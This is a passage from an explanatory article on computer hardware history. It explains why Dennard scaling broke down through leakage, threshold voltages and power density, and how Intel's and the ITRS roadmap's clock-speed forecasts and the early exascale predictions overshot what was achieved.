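# How the end of Dennard scaling and the delay of exascale computing were mispredicted

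## What do Dennard scaling, the power wall, the memory wall and exascale mean?

Dennard scaling is a rule about transistors, the microscopic switches in computer chips. If a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink together, it switches faster, while the power the chip gives off per unit of area stays constant. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published the rule in 1974, and chip makers relied on it for about thirty years. Exascale computing means carrying out at least 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, the goal of the big supercomputer programmes of the 2010s. In both cases well-informed people overestimated how fast computers would become, and electric power was a major reason.

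Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, while industry roadmaps still forecast processors running at more than 10 GHz (ten billion clock cycles per second). Supercomputing specialists later expected the first exaflop machine between 2015 and 2018. The official ranking of supercomputers first listed one in 2022.

### Transistors, clock cycles and process generations

A transistor has three connections, called the source, the drain and the gate. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that lets current pass from source to drain. Without that voltage, the current stops or nearly stops. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the supply voltage is the voltage at which the chip's circuits run. A few connected transistors can detect whether two inputs are both on, and many thousands can multiply two long numbers.

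The circuits do this in step with a clock signal. In each clock cycle, the time between one tick and the next, signals have to run through a chain of transistors and settle. At 1.5 GHz, a cycle lasts two thirds of a nanosecond. Designers can raise the clock speed by using transistors that switch faster or by putting fewer of them in the chain. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (CMOS is the standard chip technology), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues showed in 2005 that clock speeds had risen much more than faster-switching transistors alone would explain, because processor makers had also shortened the chains a great deal. Power density, the watts given off per square centimetre, had climbed along with clock speeds.

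Chip makers shrink the features on their chips in steps called process generations. Each step has historically reduced lengths to about 0.7 of their previous size. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, each transistor then takes half the area, and twice as many fit on a chip of the same size. Generations are named in nanometres, such as 130 nm and 90 nm, but the names of recent generations no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

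### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and guessed that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Moore's law describes only the number of components, so a chip could hold twice as many transistors and run no faster, or run too hot to use.

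Dennard scaling describes how speed and power change as transistors shrink. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the energy saved on each switch in theory exactly offset having more transistors and switching them more often.

People often state Moore's law as computers doubling in speed every eighteen months, which combines the effects of more transistors and faster ones. In MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark*, Cleve Moler, who co-wrote the Linpack software, calculated how much the doubling period matters over the 36 years from 1977 to 2013. Doubling every 24 months gives a factor of about 260,000, while doubling every 18 months gives about 17 million.

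Moore's law and Dennard scaling also faltered at different times. According to Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Moore's law began to slow around 2000, and by 2018 transistor counts were still growing but were about fifteen times lower than Moore had projected. They write that Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had faded to almost nothing by 2012. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) dates its breakdown earlier, to around 2005, and Horowitz and colleagues were already reporting that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130 nm generation. These dates probably conflict less than they seem to, because Horowitz and colleagues were looking at voltage, where the trouble started, and Hennessy and Patterson at power per square millimetre, where it showed up later.

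### Power, leakage and the two walls

Most of the power question comes down to one formula. A transistor's gate, together with the wire attached to it, acts as a small capacitor, a store of charge that fills when the signal goes up and empties when it goes down. The power that this takes is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance that switches in each cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles the power. Voltage counts twice over, so lowering it from 1.4 volts to 1.0 at the same clock speed cuts switching power in half. Smaller transistors could run faster without extra heat only as long as each generation also ran at a lower voltage.

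Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor that is switched off. It does no computing, and it grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. Engineers could neglect it for much of the industry's history, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* now puts it near the same order of magnitude as switching power. Designers deliberately accept some leakage to minimize total power, because a low threshold lets a chip run at a lower supply voltage without losing speed. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at leakage of about 30% of active power.

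The power wall is the point at which heat removal or power supply, and no longer the number of transistors, limits performance. Beyond it, designers can still add transistors but cannot run them all at full speed at once. The power wall held processors to around 4 GHz, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) recounts, so manufacturers put several slower processors, or cores, on one chip. This helped for a while, but with enough cores the heat adds up again and some of them have to slow down.

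The memory wall is the growing gap between how fast processors compute and how fast memory delivers data. When memory limits a program's speed, a faster processor helps little, because its arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Moler recalled that when he and his colleagues wrote Linpack in the 1970s, a multiplication took a relatively long time. By 2013, he wrote, fetching and storing numbers usually took longer than the arithmetic done on them.

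### Flop/s and the Linpack benchmark

Supercomputer builders measure speed in flop/s, floating-point operations per second. The machine stores a floating-point number as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation, and an operation is one addition or multiplication. Supercomputing figures refer to 64-bit numbers unless otherwise specified. A petaflop/s is 10^15 flop/s, an exaflop/s is 10^18 and a zettaflop/s is 10^21.

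The simplest way to get such a figure is to calculate it from a chip's specifications. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Intel's Itanium 2, which at 1.5 GHz can finish four operations per cycle and so has a theoretical peak of 6 gigaflop/s. Reaching an exaflop/s would take about 167 million of those chips, all running at their peak rate. No real program keeps every arithmetic unit busy in every cycle, so people in the field also wanted a measured number.

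That number comes from Linpack, a software package that became a benchmark more or less by accident. Its developers asked a couple of dozen sites to time it on their computers, and printed the results for 23 machines in the back of the 1979 users' guide. The task was to solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ + 2n² operations, or about 687,000 for 100 equations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. The fastest machine of 1977, a Cray-1, ran at 14 million flop/s, so it took about a twentieth of a second.

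The modern version works the same way on a much bigger scale. Whoever runs the test chooses n, normally as large as the machine's memory allows, and fills the matrix with random numbers. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires the textbook elimination method and full 64-bit arithmetic. It also forbids algorithms that use fewer operations, because the operation count comes from a formula rather than from the machine, and a shortcut would be credited with operations that the machine never performed.

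Linpack barely tests memory performance. Doubling the matrix dimension n multiplies the data by four and the arithmetic by eight, so in a very large run the processor uses each number many times once it has fetched it. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, who edit the ranking that depends on Linpack, conceded in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015) that the benchmark is "very insensitive to memory performance". Most large matrices in scientific work are sparse (nearly all their entries are zero), and programs that handle them spend much more of their time fetching data than Linpack does.

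Two newer tests show how much the choice of benchmark matters. HPCG, short for High-Performance Conjugate Gradients, imitates data-heavy scientific programs. HPL-MxP lets the machine do much of the work with shorter, less precise numbers, which many recent chips process far more quickly. The table gives the results for four exascale machines in petaflop/s, from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and their theoretical peaks, from the TOP500 (2026) list.

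| Machine | Theoretical peak | Linpack | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 2,198 | 22.00 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 17.41 | 16,700 |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 1,353 | 14.05 | 11,400 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 1,012 | 5.61 | 11,600 |

On HPCG all four run at about one per cent of their Linpack speed or less. Japan's older Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack score but reaches 16.00 petaflop/s on HPCG, nearly three quarters of LineShine's result. People in the field nearly always use "exascale" to mean an exaflop/s on Linpack, and no machine is close to that speed on HPCG.

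Energy efficiency, in gigaflop/s per watt (GF/W), is the measure used to compare power use. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts during the Linpack run, for an efficiency of 52 GF/W; El Capitan's is 61. At 50 GF/W, an exaflop/s requires 20 megawatts.

### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest computers by Linpack speed. It grew out of a count of vector computers, the dominant supercomputer design of the 1980s, which Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim had published every year since 1986. By the early 1990s so many other kinds of machine were on sale that counting vector computers no longer meant much, so Meuer and Erich Strohmaier decided to rank machines instead. The first list came out in June 1993, and a new one has followed every June and November. According to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*, the editors collected the entries by questionnaire. They reserve the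 right to check results, and they disqualify any machine whose main purpose is to rank highly. They required measured speeds from the start because some manufacturers gave estimates for systems that, according to Strohmaier and colleagues, "did not reliably function or even exist".

Owners submit systems to the TOP500 voluntarily, so the list is incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a Linpack run takes machine time away from more profitable work, and that Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. LineShine ended that absence in June 2026. A date in the TOP500 is therefore when an owner chose to report a machine, and others may have been running unreported. The list also changes more slowly than it used to. Until about 2012, about 190 of the 500 entries changed with each edition, whereas the November 2026 list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to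 TOP500 (2026).

Strohmaier and colleagues tested whether a benchmark as narrow as Linpack still tracks progress by comparing it with the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for outstanding performance on a real scientific application. From 1993 to 2014, the winning programs ran on average at half the Linpack speed of the top-ranked machine, but the two series grew at almost the same rate, by factors of 1.85 and 1.89 a year. Strohmaier and colleagues were defending a list they edit, and prize-winning programs are better tuned than most, but the comparison is decent evidence that Linpack overstates a machine's speed more than it distorts the trend over the years.

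### Trends, targets and forecasts

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster can extrapolate it by fitting a line to past data and extending it. The method is quick and needs no knowledge of what drives the growth, but the forecast is very sensitive to the slope. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the performance of the slowest machine on the TOP500 grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and 1.55 a year after that. Over ten years, the old rate gives a 646-fold gain and the new one an 80-fold gain, so a forecaster who used the old rate would end up eight times too high. A thousandfold improvement takes just under 11 years at the old rate and nearly 16 at the new one.

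The fitted line showed no sign of this. The old growth rate was the product of two trends: the speed of each processor grew by a factor of about 1.45 a year, and the number of processors per machine by 1.29. After 2008, speed per processor kept growing as before, but the number of processors grew by a factor of only 1.07 a year. Some years later, the TOP500 editors looked back on two decades of lists and still called their project "an exceptionally reliable tool for forecasting developments in performance".

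A forecast is a belief about what will happen, while a target is a value that an industry or programme sets itself and can help achieve with money and effort. Chip makers used Moore's law as a target for decades, which is part of why it held. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's consensus roadmap until 2016, mixed forecasts and targets. Its values for future years described what the industry would need to stay on its historical trend, but many readers took them as predictions.

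Supercomputing is a clearer example because it had both a trend forecast and a government plan. In the early 2000s, Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues extended the TOP500 trend in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*. They expected a 100-teraflop/s machine by 2005 and the first petaflop/s machine in about 2010. The US Department of Energy, which needed supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons, planned to reach 100 teraflop/s a year or two sooner than the trend implied, though it was counting theoretical peak speed. The first petaflop/s machine was Roadrunner, which the department bought for its Los Alamos laboratory. It arrived in 2008, about two years earlier than the trend implied.

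## Why did smaller transistors stop running faster at the same power?

Dennard scaling works because shrinking a transistor and its voltages by the same factor leaves the electric field inside it unchanged. Field strength is voltage divided by distance, so multiplying both by 0.7 does not change it. Electrons then move at the same speed over a shorter path. Engineers also call the rule constant-field scaling.

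Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, tested the idea on a typical commercial transistor, whose channel (the path from source to drain) was five micrometres long. They divided every dimension by five, including the thickness of the silicon dioxide that insulates the gate from the channel. They also cut the voltages to a fifth and raised the concentration of impurities in the silicon fivefold. They built and measured both versions. When they multiplied the small transistor's voltages and currents by five, its current-voltage curves nearly matched the large one's.

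The insulator had to get thinner along with the rest of the transistor. If the channel becomes short while the insulator stays thick, the drain's field reaches under the gate and starts to turn the transistor on without the gate.

### The sum for one generation

One process generation shrinks a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size. A gate's capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of its insulator, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7 of its previous value. Voltage and current also each fall to 0.7. A circuit's delay is the time it takes to charge the next gate, which is capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7. The clock can therefore run about 1.4 times as fast.

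Energy per switch is capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 of its old value. Each circuit switches 1.4 times as often, which brings its power to 0.49 of the old value. Twice as many circuits fit on the same area, so power density stays the same.

In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), the IBM engineers Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated the effect of keeping the voltage fixed while shrinking everything else, assuming that circuits would still speed up by the full scaling factor.

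| After one shrink to 0.7 | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per circuit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Power per circuit | 0.49 | 1 |
| Circuits per unit area | 2 | 2 |
| Power density | 1 | 2 |

Power density doubles with each generation, so after two generations a 60-watt processor would become a 240-watt one of the same size. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the limit of air cooling at about 130 watts. Even if the clock speed is held constant, power density rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation, because each circuit uses 30% less power but twice as many fit in the same area.

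### Why the threshold voltage could not keep falling

To keep transistors fast, designers had to lower the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage. The current through a switched-on transistor depends roughly on the difference between the two. With a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the difference is 0.9 volts. Lowering only the supply by 30% shrinks that difference by 40%, which slows the circuit.

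The obstacle to that is the thermal energy of electrons. The threshold acts as a barrier that electrons have to climb to get from source to drain. At any temperature above absolute zero, some electrons have much more energy than average, and a few of them get over the barrier even when the transistor is off. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, on a scale set by the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. The thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. It depends only on temperature, so shrinking a transistor doesn't change it, as Dennard's 1974 paper had already noted.

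In a formula, leakage is proportional to

exp(−Vth / (m × kT/q))

where Vth is the threshold voltage and m, typically about 1.3, reflects the gate's imperfect control of the barrier. To change leakage tenfold, the threshold has to move by m × kT/q × 2.3, because 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. This gives 78 millivolts at room temperature. A working chip is hotter. At 100°C the thermal voltage is 32 millivolts and the answer is about 96, so engineers commonly reckon with 100 millivolts per factor of ten.

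Historically, thresholds were around 800 millivolts, according to the National Research Council. Suppose that one falls to 0.7 of its value in each generation, as Dennard scaling requires:

- From 800 to 560 millivolts, leakage rises about 250-fold.
- From 560 to 390, it rises about 50-fold.
- From 390 to 270, it rises 15-fold.
- From 270 to 190, it rises between six- and sevenfold.

In total, leakage grows a bit over a millionfold. The early steps multiply it by far the most, but they didn't matter because leakage was still negligible after growing 250 times. The last steps multiply it by much less, but they cause the problem because leakage is no longer tiny by then. This makes the limit hard to predict from a trend, since leakage stays negligible for several generations and then becomes significant within one or two.

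In *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (2002), Yuan Taur allowed an average leakage of a few times 10⁻⁸ amperes for each switched-off transistor on a chip with 100 million transistors. At 30 nanoamperes each, the chip leaks 3 amperes, or 3 watts at a supply of one volt. Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts raises the loss to 30 watts, on a processor that already uses 50 to 100 watts for its actual work. Taur concluded that thresholds could not go much below 0.2 volts at operating temperature. Since a fast circuit needs a threshold of around 0.3 times its supply voltage or less, he estimated the minimum supply voltage at about one volt.

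Cooling the chip far below room temperature would lower the thermal voltage, but refrigeration usually uses more energy than it saves. Manufacturing variation also increases power use. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues estimated that leakage varied about tenfold between chips of the same design, equivalent to a 100-millivolt difference in threshold voltage. Designers have to set the threshold high enough for the leakiest chip they are willing to sell, then raise the supply voltage to recover the lost speed. In their model, a chip that needed no such margin could run just as fast on half the energy.

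### What happened to the voltages

Supply voltages did not always fall in proportion to feature size. For four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, chip makers kept the supply at 5 volts while feature sizes fell from 2 micrometres to 0.5. This was possible because they had just moved to CMOS, which draws power mainly when a circuit switches and so needed about a tenth of the power of the older technology. From then on, Horowitz and colleagues found, the supply followed a rule of ten volts per micrometre of feature size: about 2.5 volts at 250 nm and 1.3 at 130 nm. High-performance processors departed from this rule one generation early, at 180 nm. At 90 nm the rule gave 0.9 volts, but fast chips used between 1 and 1.2.

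Danowitz, Kelley, Horowitz and colleagues at Stanford later collected data on 790 processors and reported in *CPU DB* that voltage had fallen only with the square root of feature size between the 0.6-micrometre and 130 nm generations. Dennard and his two co-authors saw the same trend in their own records. Because two separate sets of data support it, the square-root trend probably describes this period better than Dennard's rule that voltage falls in proportion to feature size. If so, the industry was departing from Dennard scaling long before it broke down. Under the square-root trend, each generation's voltage is 0.84 times the previous one's instead of 0.7 times, so power density rises about 1.4 times per generation even if clock speeds rise only as fast as transistor speeds. Chip makers accepted the extra heat because a higher voltage gave them faster circuits and more protection against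 electrical noise.

Up to the 130 nm generation, designers lowered the threshold voltage as transistors shrank. After that, as Horowitz and colleagues described it, designers chose the threshold and supply voltages together to reach the required speed with the least energy. Energy is lowest when leakage is about 30% of active power, but it stays within 10% of that minimum when leakage is anywhere from 20% to 100% of active power.

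Dennard scaling lowers the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage, but the best threshold rises as the supply falls. For a simple circuit in 90 nm technology, it was 182 millivolts at a supply of 1 volt and 321 millivolts at 0.55 volts. At a lower supply voltage, each switch uses less energy and each clock cycle takes longer, so the same leakage makes up a larger share of the energy used. A chip maker who lowers the supply today therefore has to raise the threshold to limit leakage, and accept slower circuits. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues concluded that fast chips had reached their best threshold at 90 nm. Lowering both voltages in the next generation would use more total power for the same performance than leaving them unchanged.

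### Where the clock speed came from

Physical limits made rising power density unavoidable from around 2004, but it had already increased about 30-fold since the mid-1980s. Horowitz and colleagues mainly blamed this earlier increase on the methods designers had used to speed up processors. Clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation, while Dennard scaling alone would have raised them by a factor of only 1.4.

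The rest came from shorter chains of transistors, which designers got by pipelining. A pipelined processor breaks the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and each stage gets one clock cycle. Small circuits called latches, placed between the stages, hold each result until the next cycle. Engineers measure the length of a clock cycle in FO4 delays. One FO4 is the time that an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, takes to drive four copies of itself. Since an FO4 gets shorter as transistors improve, the count measures how much work fits into a cycle, regardless of the technology.

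Intel's processor clocks sped up about 60-fold between 1990 and 2002, from 33 MHz to 2 GHz, according to Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*. Faster transistors contributed a factor of 8, and shorter pipeline stages, which cut the clock cycle from 84 FO4 to 12, contributed a factor of 7. Over the six steps from 1000 nm to 130 nm, this is 1.41 per generation from transistors and 1.38 from shorter stages, which together roughly doubled the clock speed each generation. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that if clocks had followed transistor speed alone, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz.

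Pipeline stages can't keep getting shorter for as long as manufacturers can keep shrinking transistors, since a cycle of 12 FO4 has little left to cut. To find the limit, Hrishikesh and colleagues simulated a processor similar to the Alpha 21264, a fast design of the late 1990s, with pipelines of different depths. Latches and clock imperfections take up about 1.8 FO4 of every cycle, however short it is. A deeper pipeline also loses more cycles whenever the processor mispredicts which instructions come next and has to start over. In a simple version of the design, cutting the useful work per stage from 10 FO4 to 6 raised the clock by 50% but performance by only 9%. For ordinary programs the best cycle was about 8 FO4, which allowed a clock about one and a half times as fast as a 12 FO4 cycle did. They estimated that deeper pipelines could still improve performance by at most a factor of two.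 Two years earlier, in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues had warned that gains from faster clocks were diminishing.

Those simulations ignored power. *Optimizing pipelines for power and performance* included it and found that the best clock cycle was around 18 FO4. By that measure, the pipelines in Intel's 2002 designs were already much deeper than was sensible. According to the National Research Council, a Pentium 4 built in the same technology as Intel's older 486 would be about 6 times as fast but draw 23 times the power, so it would use about 4 times as much energy per instruction.

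Danowitz and colleagues calculate that changes in feature size, voltage and clock speed should have raised power density 200-fold between the 386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4. It rose only about 32-fold because designers also found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Those savings later levelled off at about eightfold.

Falling voltage and shorter pipeline stages had both made clocks faster, and both reached their limits within a few years of each other. If voltage had kept falling, clocks would have kept rising by a factor of 1.4 per generation at constant power, even with pipelines at their limit. If only the voltage had stopped falling, designers could have kept shortening the stages for a while, though the chips would have run hotter. Instead, designers went back to longer stages that do more per tick. Transistors continued to get faster after 2000,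 but the longer stages used up the gain.

### The insulator runs out of atoms

Current also leaked through the insulator between the gate and the channel. This insulator had thinned from about 100 nanometres in the 1960s to 1.2 nanometres, or about five atoms, in the 90 nm generation, which went into production in 2003. Electrons can cross a layer this thin without climbing over the barrier it forms. An electron behaves like a wave, and when the wave is wider than the insulator, the electron has some chance of appearing on the other side, an effect called tunnelling. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), written by four Intel engineers, reported that this gate leakage had risen about 100-fold over three generations.

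Lowering the voltage barely reduces the tunnelling current in films this thin. Taur had put the minimum usable thickness of silicon dioxide at between 1.0 and 1.5 nanometres, and Intel did stop within that range. Its 65 nm generation kept the 1.2 nanometre layer of the generation before it.

This problem could be solved because a transistor needs capacitance from its insulator, and making the insulator thinner is only one way to increase it. Capacitance also depends on how strongly the material responds to an electric field, which is measured by the dielectric constant, k. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. Physics Today's *semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* gives a value six to eight times as high for hafnium oxide, the basis of the material that replaced it. In principle, a layer of hafnium oxide can be six to eight times as thick and still give the gate the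 same control over the channel.

Intel took about a decade to bring the new insulator into production. The search began in the late 1990s, and for the first two years every candidate worked badly because electric charge got stuck in tiny gaps in the layers. Bohr and colleagues solved that by depositing the material one layer of atoms at a time. But the transistors then needed too much voltage to switch on and passed current slowly, because of the way the new insulator interacted with the silicon gate above it. The engineers replaced the silicon gate with metal, which required a different metal for each of the two types of transistor in CMOS. They had working transistors in 2003 and started volume production at 45 nm in 2007.

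New Electronics' *Intel uses high k and metal gates in 45nm process* reported that gate leakage fell tenfold, source-drain leakage fell more than fivefold, and the transistors delivered 20% more current. But because source-drain leakage changes tenfold for every 100 millivolts of threshold voltage, a fivefold cut lets a chip maker lower the threshold by only about 70 millivolts, and only once. The new materials removed the obstacle to making transistors smaller, but they did not change the thermal voltage, so Dennard scaling did not come back.

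### What continued after the break

Transistors kept shrinking. Danowitz and colleagues found that new process generations came slightly faster after 90 nm, about every two years instead of every two to three. Intel's first 45 nm processors had more than 400 million transistors in the dual-core version and more than 800 million in the quad-core version.

The obvious use for the extra transistors was more cores. By an Intel rule of thumb, doubling the transistors in a single processor gave only about 50% more performance, whereas two cores can do twice the work if the program splits evenly between them. Two cores at half the clock speed do as much work as one at full speed, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops by a fifth, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 of the original power. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues projected that, with modest cuts in voltage, a 32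 nm chip could hold four times as many processors as a 65 nm chip, each about 32% faster, within the same total power. They assumed that manufacturers would control the variation in threshold voltage.

The trade works only while the supply voltage can still be lowered. Once the voltage is near its minimum, one more generation doubles the number of transistors but cuts the energy of each switch by only 30%. The National Research Council calculated that if the new chip runs as fast as its transistors allow, half of it draws as much power as the whole old chip, so the other half has to stay off. The new chip then does about 1.4 times as much work as the old one, whereas Dennard scaling would have given nearly three times as much.

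## What clock speeds did the industry forecast, and what did it get?

Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 200 MHz in 1996, 1.5 GHz at the end of 2000 and 3.8 GHz in late 2004. Then the increase nearly stopped, and in 2010 the fastest desktop chip on the market reached 3.9 GHz. Forecasts made before 2000 were mostly too low. Those made in the early 2000s were fairly accurate for a few years and then several times too high.

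### Intel's own forecasts

In 1989, Albert Yu and his colleagues at Intel forecast clock speeds of 150 MHz for 1996 and 250 MHz for 2000. Yu, who headed the company's microprocessor products, checked those forecasts in *The Future of Microprocessors* (1996), when Intel's Pentium Pro already ran at 200 MHz. The Pentium 4 of 2000 ran six times as fast as the forecast for that year.

The 1989 group correctly predicted that manufacturing would reach features of 0.35 micrometres in 1996, the size Intel was then producing. Yu attributed the extra speed to new processor designs and circuit techniques, including shorter pipeline stages.

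Yu's new forecast was 900 MHz for 2000 (the article's text has "about 700 MHz") and 4 GHz for 2006. The 2006 figure was only 5% above the 3.8 GHz that Intel had reached by then, because two errors cancelled out. Real clocks in 2000 were 1.7 times as fast as Yu expected, but they stopped rising after 2004, and his forecast caught up. Extending his curve by four years gives about 11 GHz for 2010, nearly three times the actual speed. Yu also listed power among the barriers and wrote that processors would need supply voltages far below 1 volt, but voltages never fell that far.

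Expectations had risen a lot by 2001, when Pat Gelsinger of Intel forecast 20 to 30 GHz for 2010 in a paper that also warned that chips on this path would become too hot to cool. Two or three years later, when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, the book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems* forecast 10 GHz in five years. This simply extended the trend of clock speeds doubling every three years, which would have multiplied them by 3.2 in five years.

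### How the roadmap's engineers calculated a clock speed

The ITRS was a much larger effort. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reports that more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. New editions came out in odd-numbered years and covered the next 15 years. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, chaired the working group on chip design, which supplied the clock speed forecasts.

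Through 2000, the roadmap's model doubled clock speed with each process generation. Its predictions were accurate for a while. The 1999 edition forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001, and Design & Reuse (2001), an industry news site, reported that processor makers were reaching that speed.

For the 2001 edition, the design group dropped the doubling of clock speed because pipeline stages could not keep getting shorter. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) gives the limits in FO4 delays. A clean clock pulse needs a cycle of at least six to eight FO4, and the latches between stages use up one to three more. Adding two 64-bit numbers or reading the nearest on-chip memory sets a practical minimum of about 14 to 16 FO4. The group therefore let the cycle shrink to 16 FO4 at the 90 nm generation and kept it there, so the clock could then speed up only as fast as transistors did.

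The forecast then comes down to one formula:

f = 1 / (N × 14 × τ)

where N is the number of FO4 delays per cycle and τ is the transistor's own delay, its capacitance times voltage divided by current. The factor of 14 converts that delay into an FO4. For 2010 the roadmap had a τ of 0.39 picoseconds. One FO4 is then about 5.5 picoseconds and a cycle of 16 of them is 87 picoseconds, which gives 11.4 GHz. The printed figure is 11.5. The same calculation gives 19.4 GHz for 2013 and 27.9 GHz for 2016, where the roadmap has 19.3 and 28.8, so this is almost certainly how the group got its numbers.

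The weak point in the clock calculation was τ, the transistor delay. The forecast took its growth rate from τ, and that rate was extrapolated from the past trend. A separate working group on transistors aimed to make them about 17% faster every year because that was the historical rate, then looked for voltages and dimensions that would achieve this. In its projections, the threshold voltage of fast processors fell from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.021 in 2010 and 0.003 in 2013, and leakage per transistor width rose a thousandfold by 2016. Taur estimated that the lowest workable threshold was about 0.2 volts.

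The formula did not include power. In the same chapter, the design group calculated that processors built in the existing way would exceed the limits of their cooling by a factor of more than 20 by the end of the roadmap, but it did not change the forecast clock speeds.

The clock speeds were partly forecasts and partly targets. The foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) claims to predict the industry's main trends, but Kahng's slides list "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the tensions in the project. Other working groups treated the clock speeds as requirements that their own technology had to meet.

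The clock speed in the tables is the "on-chip local clock", the highest speed that signals can reach over short distances on a high-performance chip. Models up to 2000 included the time signals spend in wires. The 2001 model left it out, on the grounds that designers would give signals several cycles to travel long distances across the chip.

Kahng's slides also contain a much more modest scenario from the 2000 update, labelled as having no innovation beyond shorter transistor gates. In it, clock speed starts at 1.2 GHz in 1999 and doubles every four years until 2005, then every six, reaching 3.4 GHz in 2005 and about 6 GHz in 2010. This scenario was closer to what happened than any official table before 2007.

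### Intel drops its faster designs

The 2001 edition's forecasts were accurate for a few years. It forecast 3.1 GHz for 2003 and 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel's fastest desktop chips reached 3.2 and 3.8 GHz in those years, within about 5% of the forecasts.

But Intel had already changed course. In May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the current Pentium 4, along with Jayhawk, the server version. In October it also gave up on selling a 4 GHz Pentium 4. The 90 nm process had been disappointing. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, a record of the fastest chip from each manufacturing process, notes that its gains came so late that makers were still releasing faster 130 nm chips long after it was introduced. The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.46 GHz on the 130 nm process and 3.8 GHz on the 90 nm process, a gain of 10%, whereas a new generation had once doubled clock speed.

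Intel and AMD both began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005. In 1989, Yu and his colleagues had already expected the processor of 2000 to contain several general-purpose processors working in parallel, a forecast Yu counted as a miss in 1996. The 2001 roadmap assumed several cores per chip from the 130 nm generation on, with the number doubling every generation. It correctly identified multiple cores as the main alternative to faster clocks, but it forecast faster clocks as well.

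The switch to several cores was a gamble, because most existing programs could use only one core at a time. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2010, David Patterson of Berkeley compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a long throw in American football made in the hope that someone will catch it. He argued that chip makers had made the switch without a clear idea of how people would program the new chips.

### The roadmap after 2004

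The 2005 edition, published more than a year after Intel's cancellations, had higher clock forecasts than the 2001 edition. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) forecasts 15.1 GHz for 2010, 23.0 for 2013, 39.7 for 2016 and 73.1 for 2020. Its figure for 2005 was 5.2 GHz, although nobody was selling a desktop chip faster than 3.8 GHz.

Almost all of the increase for 2010 came from one changed assumption. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) lowers the shortest practical cycle from 16 FO4 to 12 because the design group now believed better circuits made this possible. Multiplying the old 11.5 GHz by 16/12 gives 15.3 GHz, close to the new figure. The pipeline research that accounted for power had found a longer cycle, around 18 FO4, to be best.

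The group had also not recalculated the row for the 2005 edition. Peter Zeitzoff gave a talk on the roadmap before that edition appeared, and his clock speeds match the edition's for every year that both cover. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, attribute the row to the 2003 edition. The group had therefore settled on these values before Intel cancelled Tejas, and it reused them unchanged in the next edition.

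In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the US industry on the roadmap committee, called the new proposal "significantly more aggressive" on several other scaling parameters, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005).

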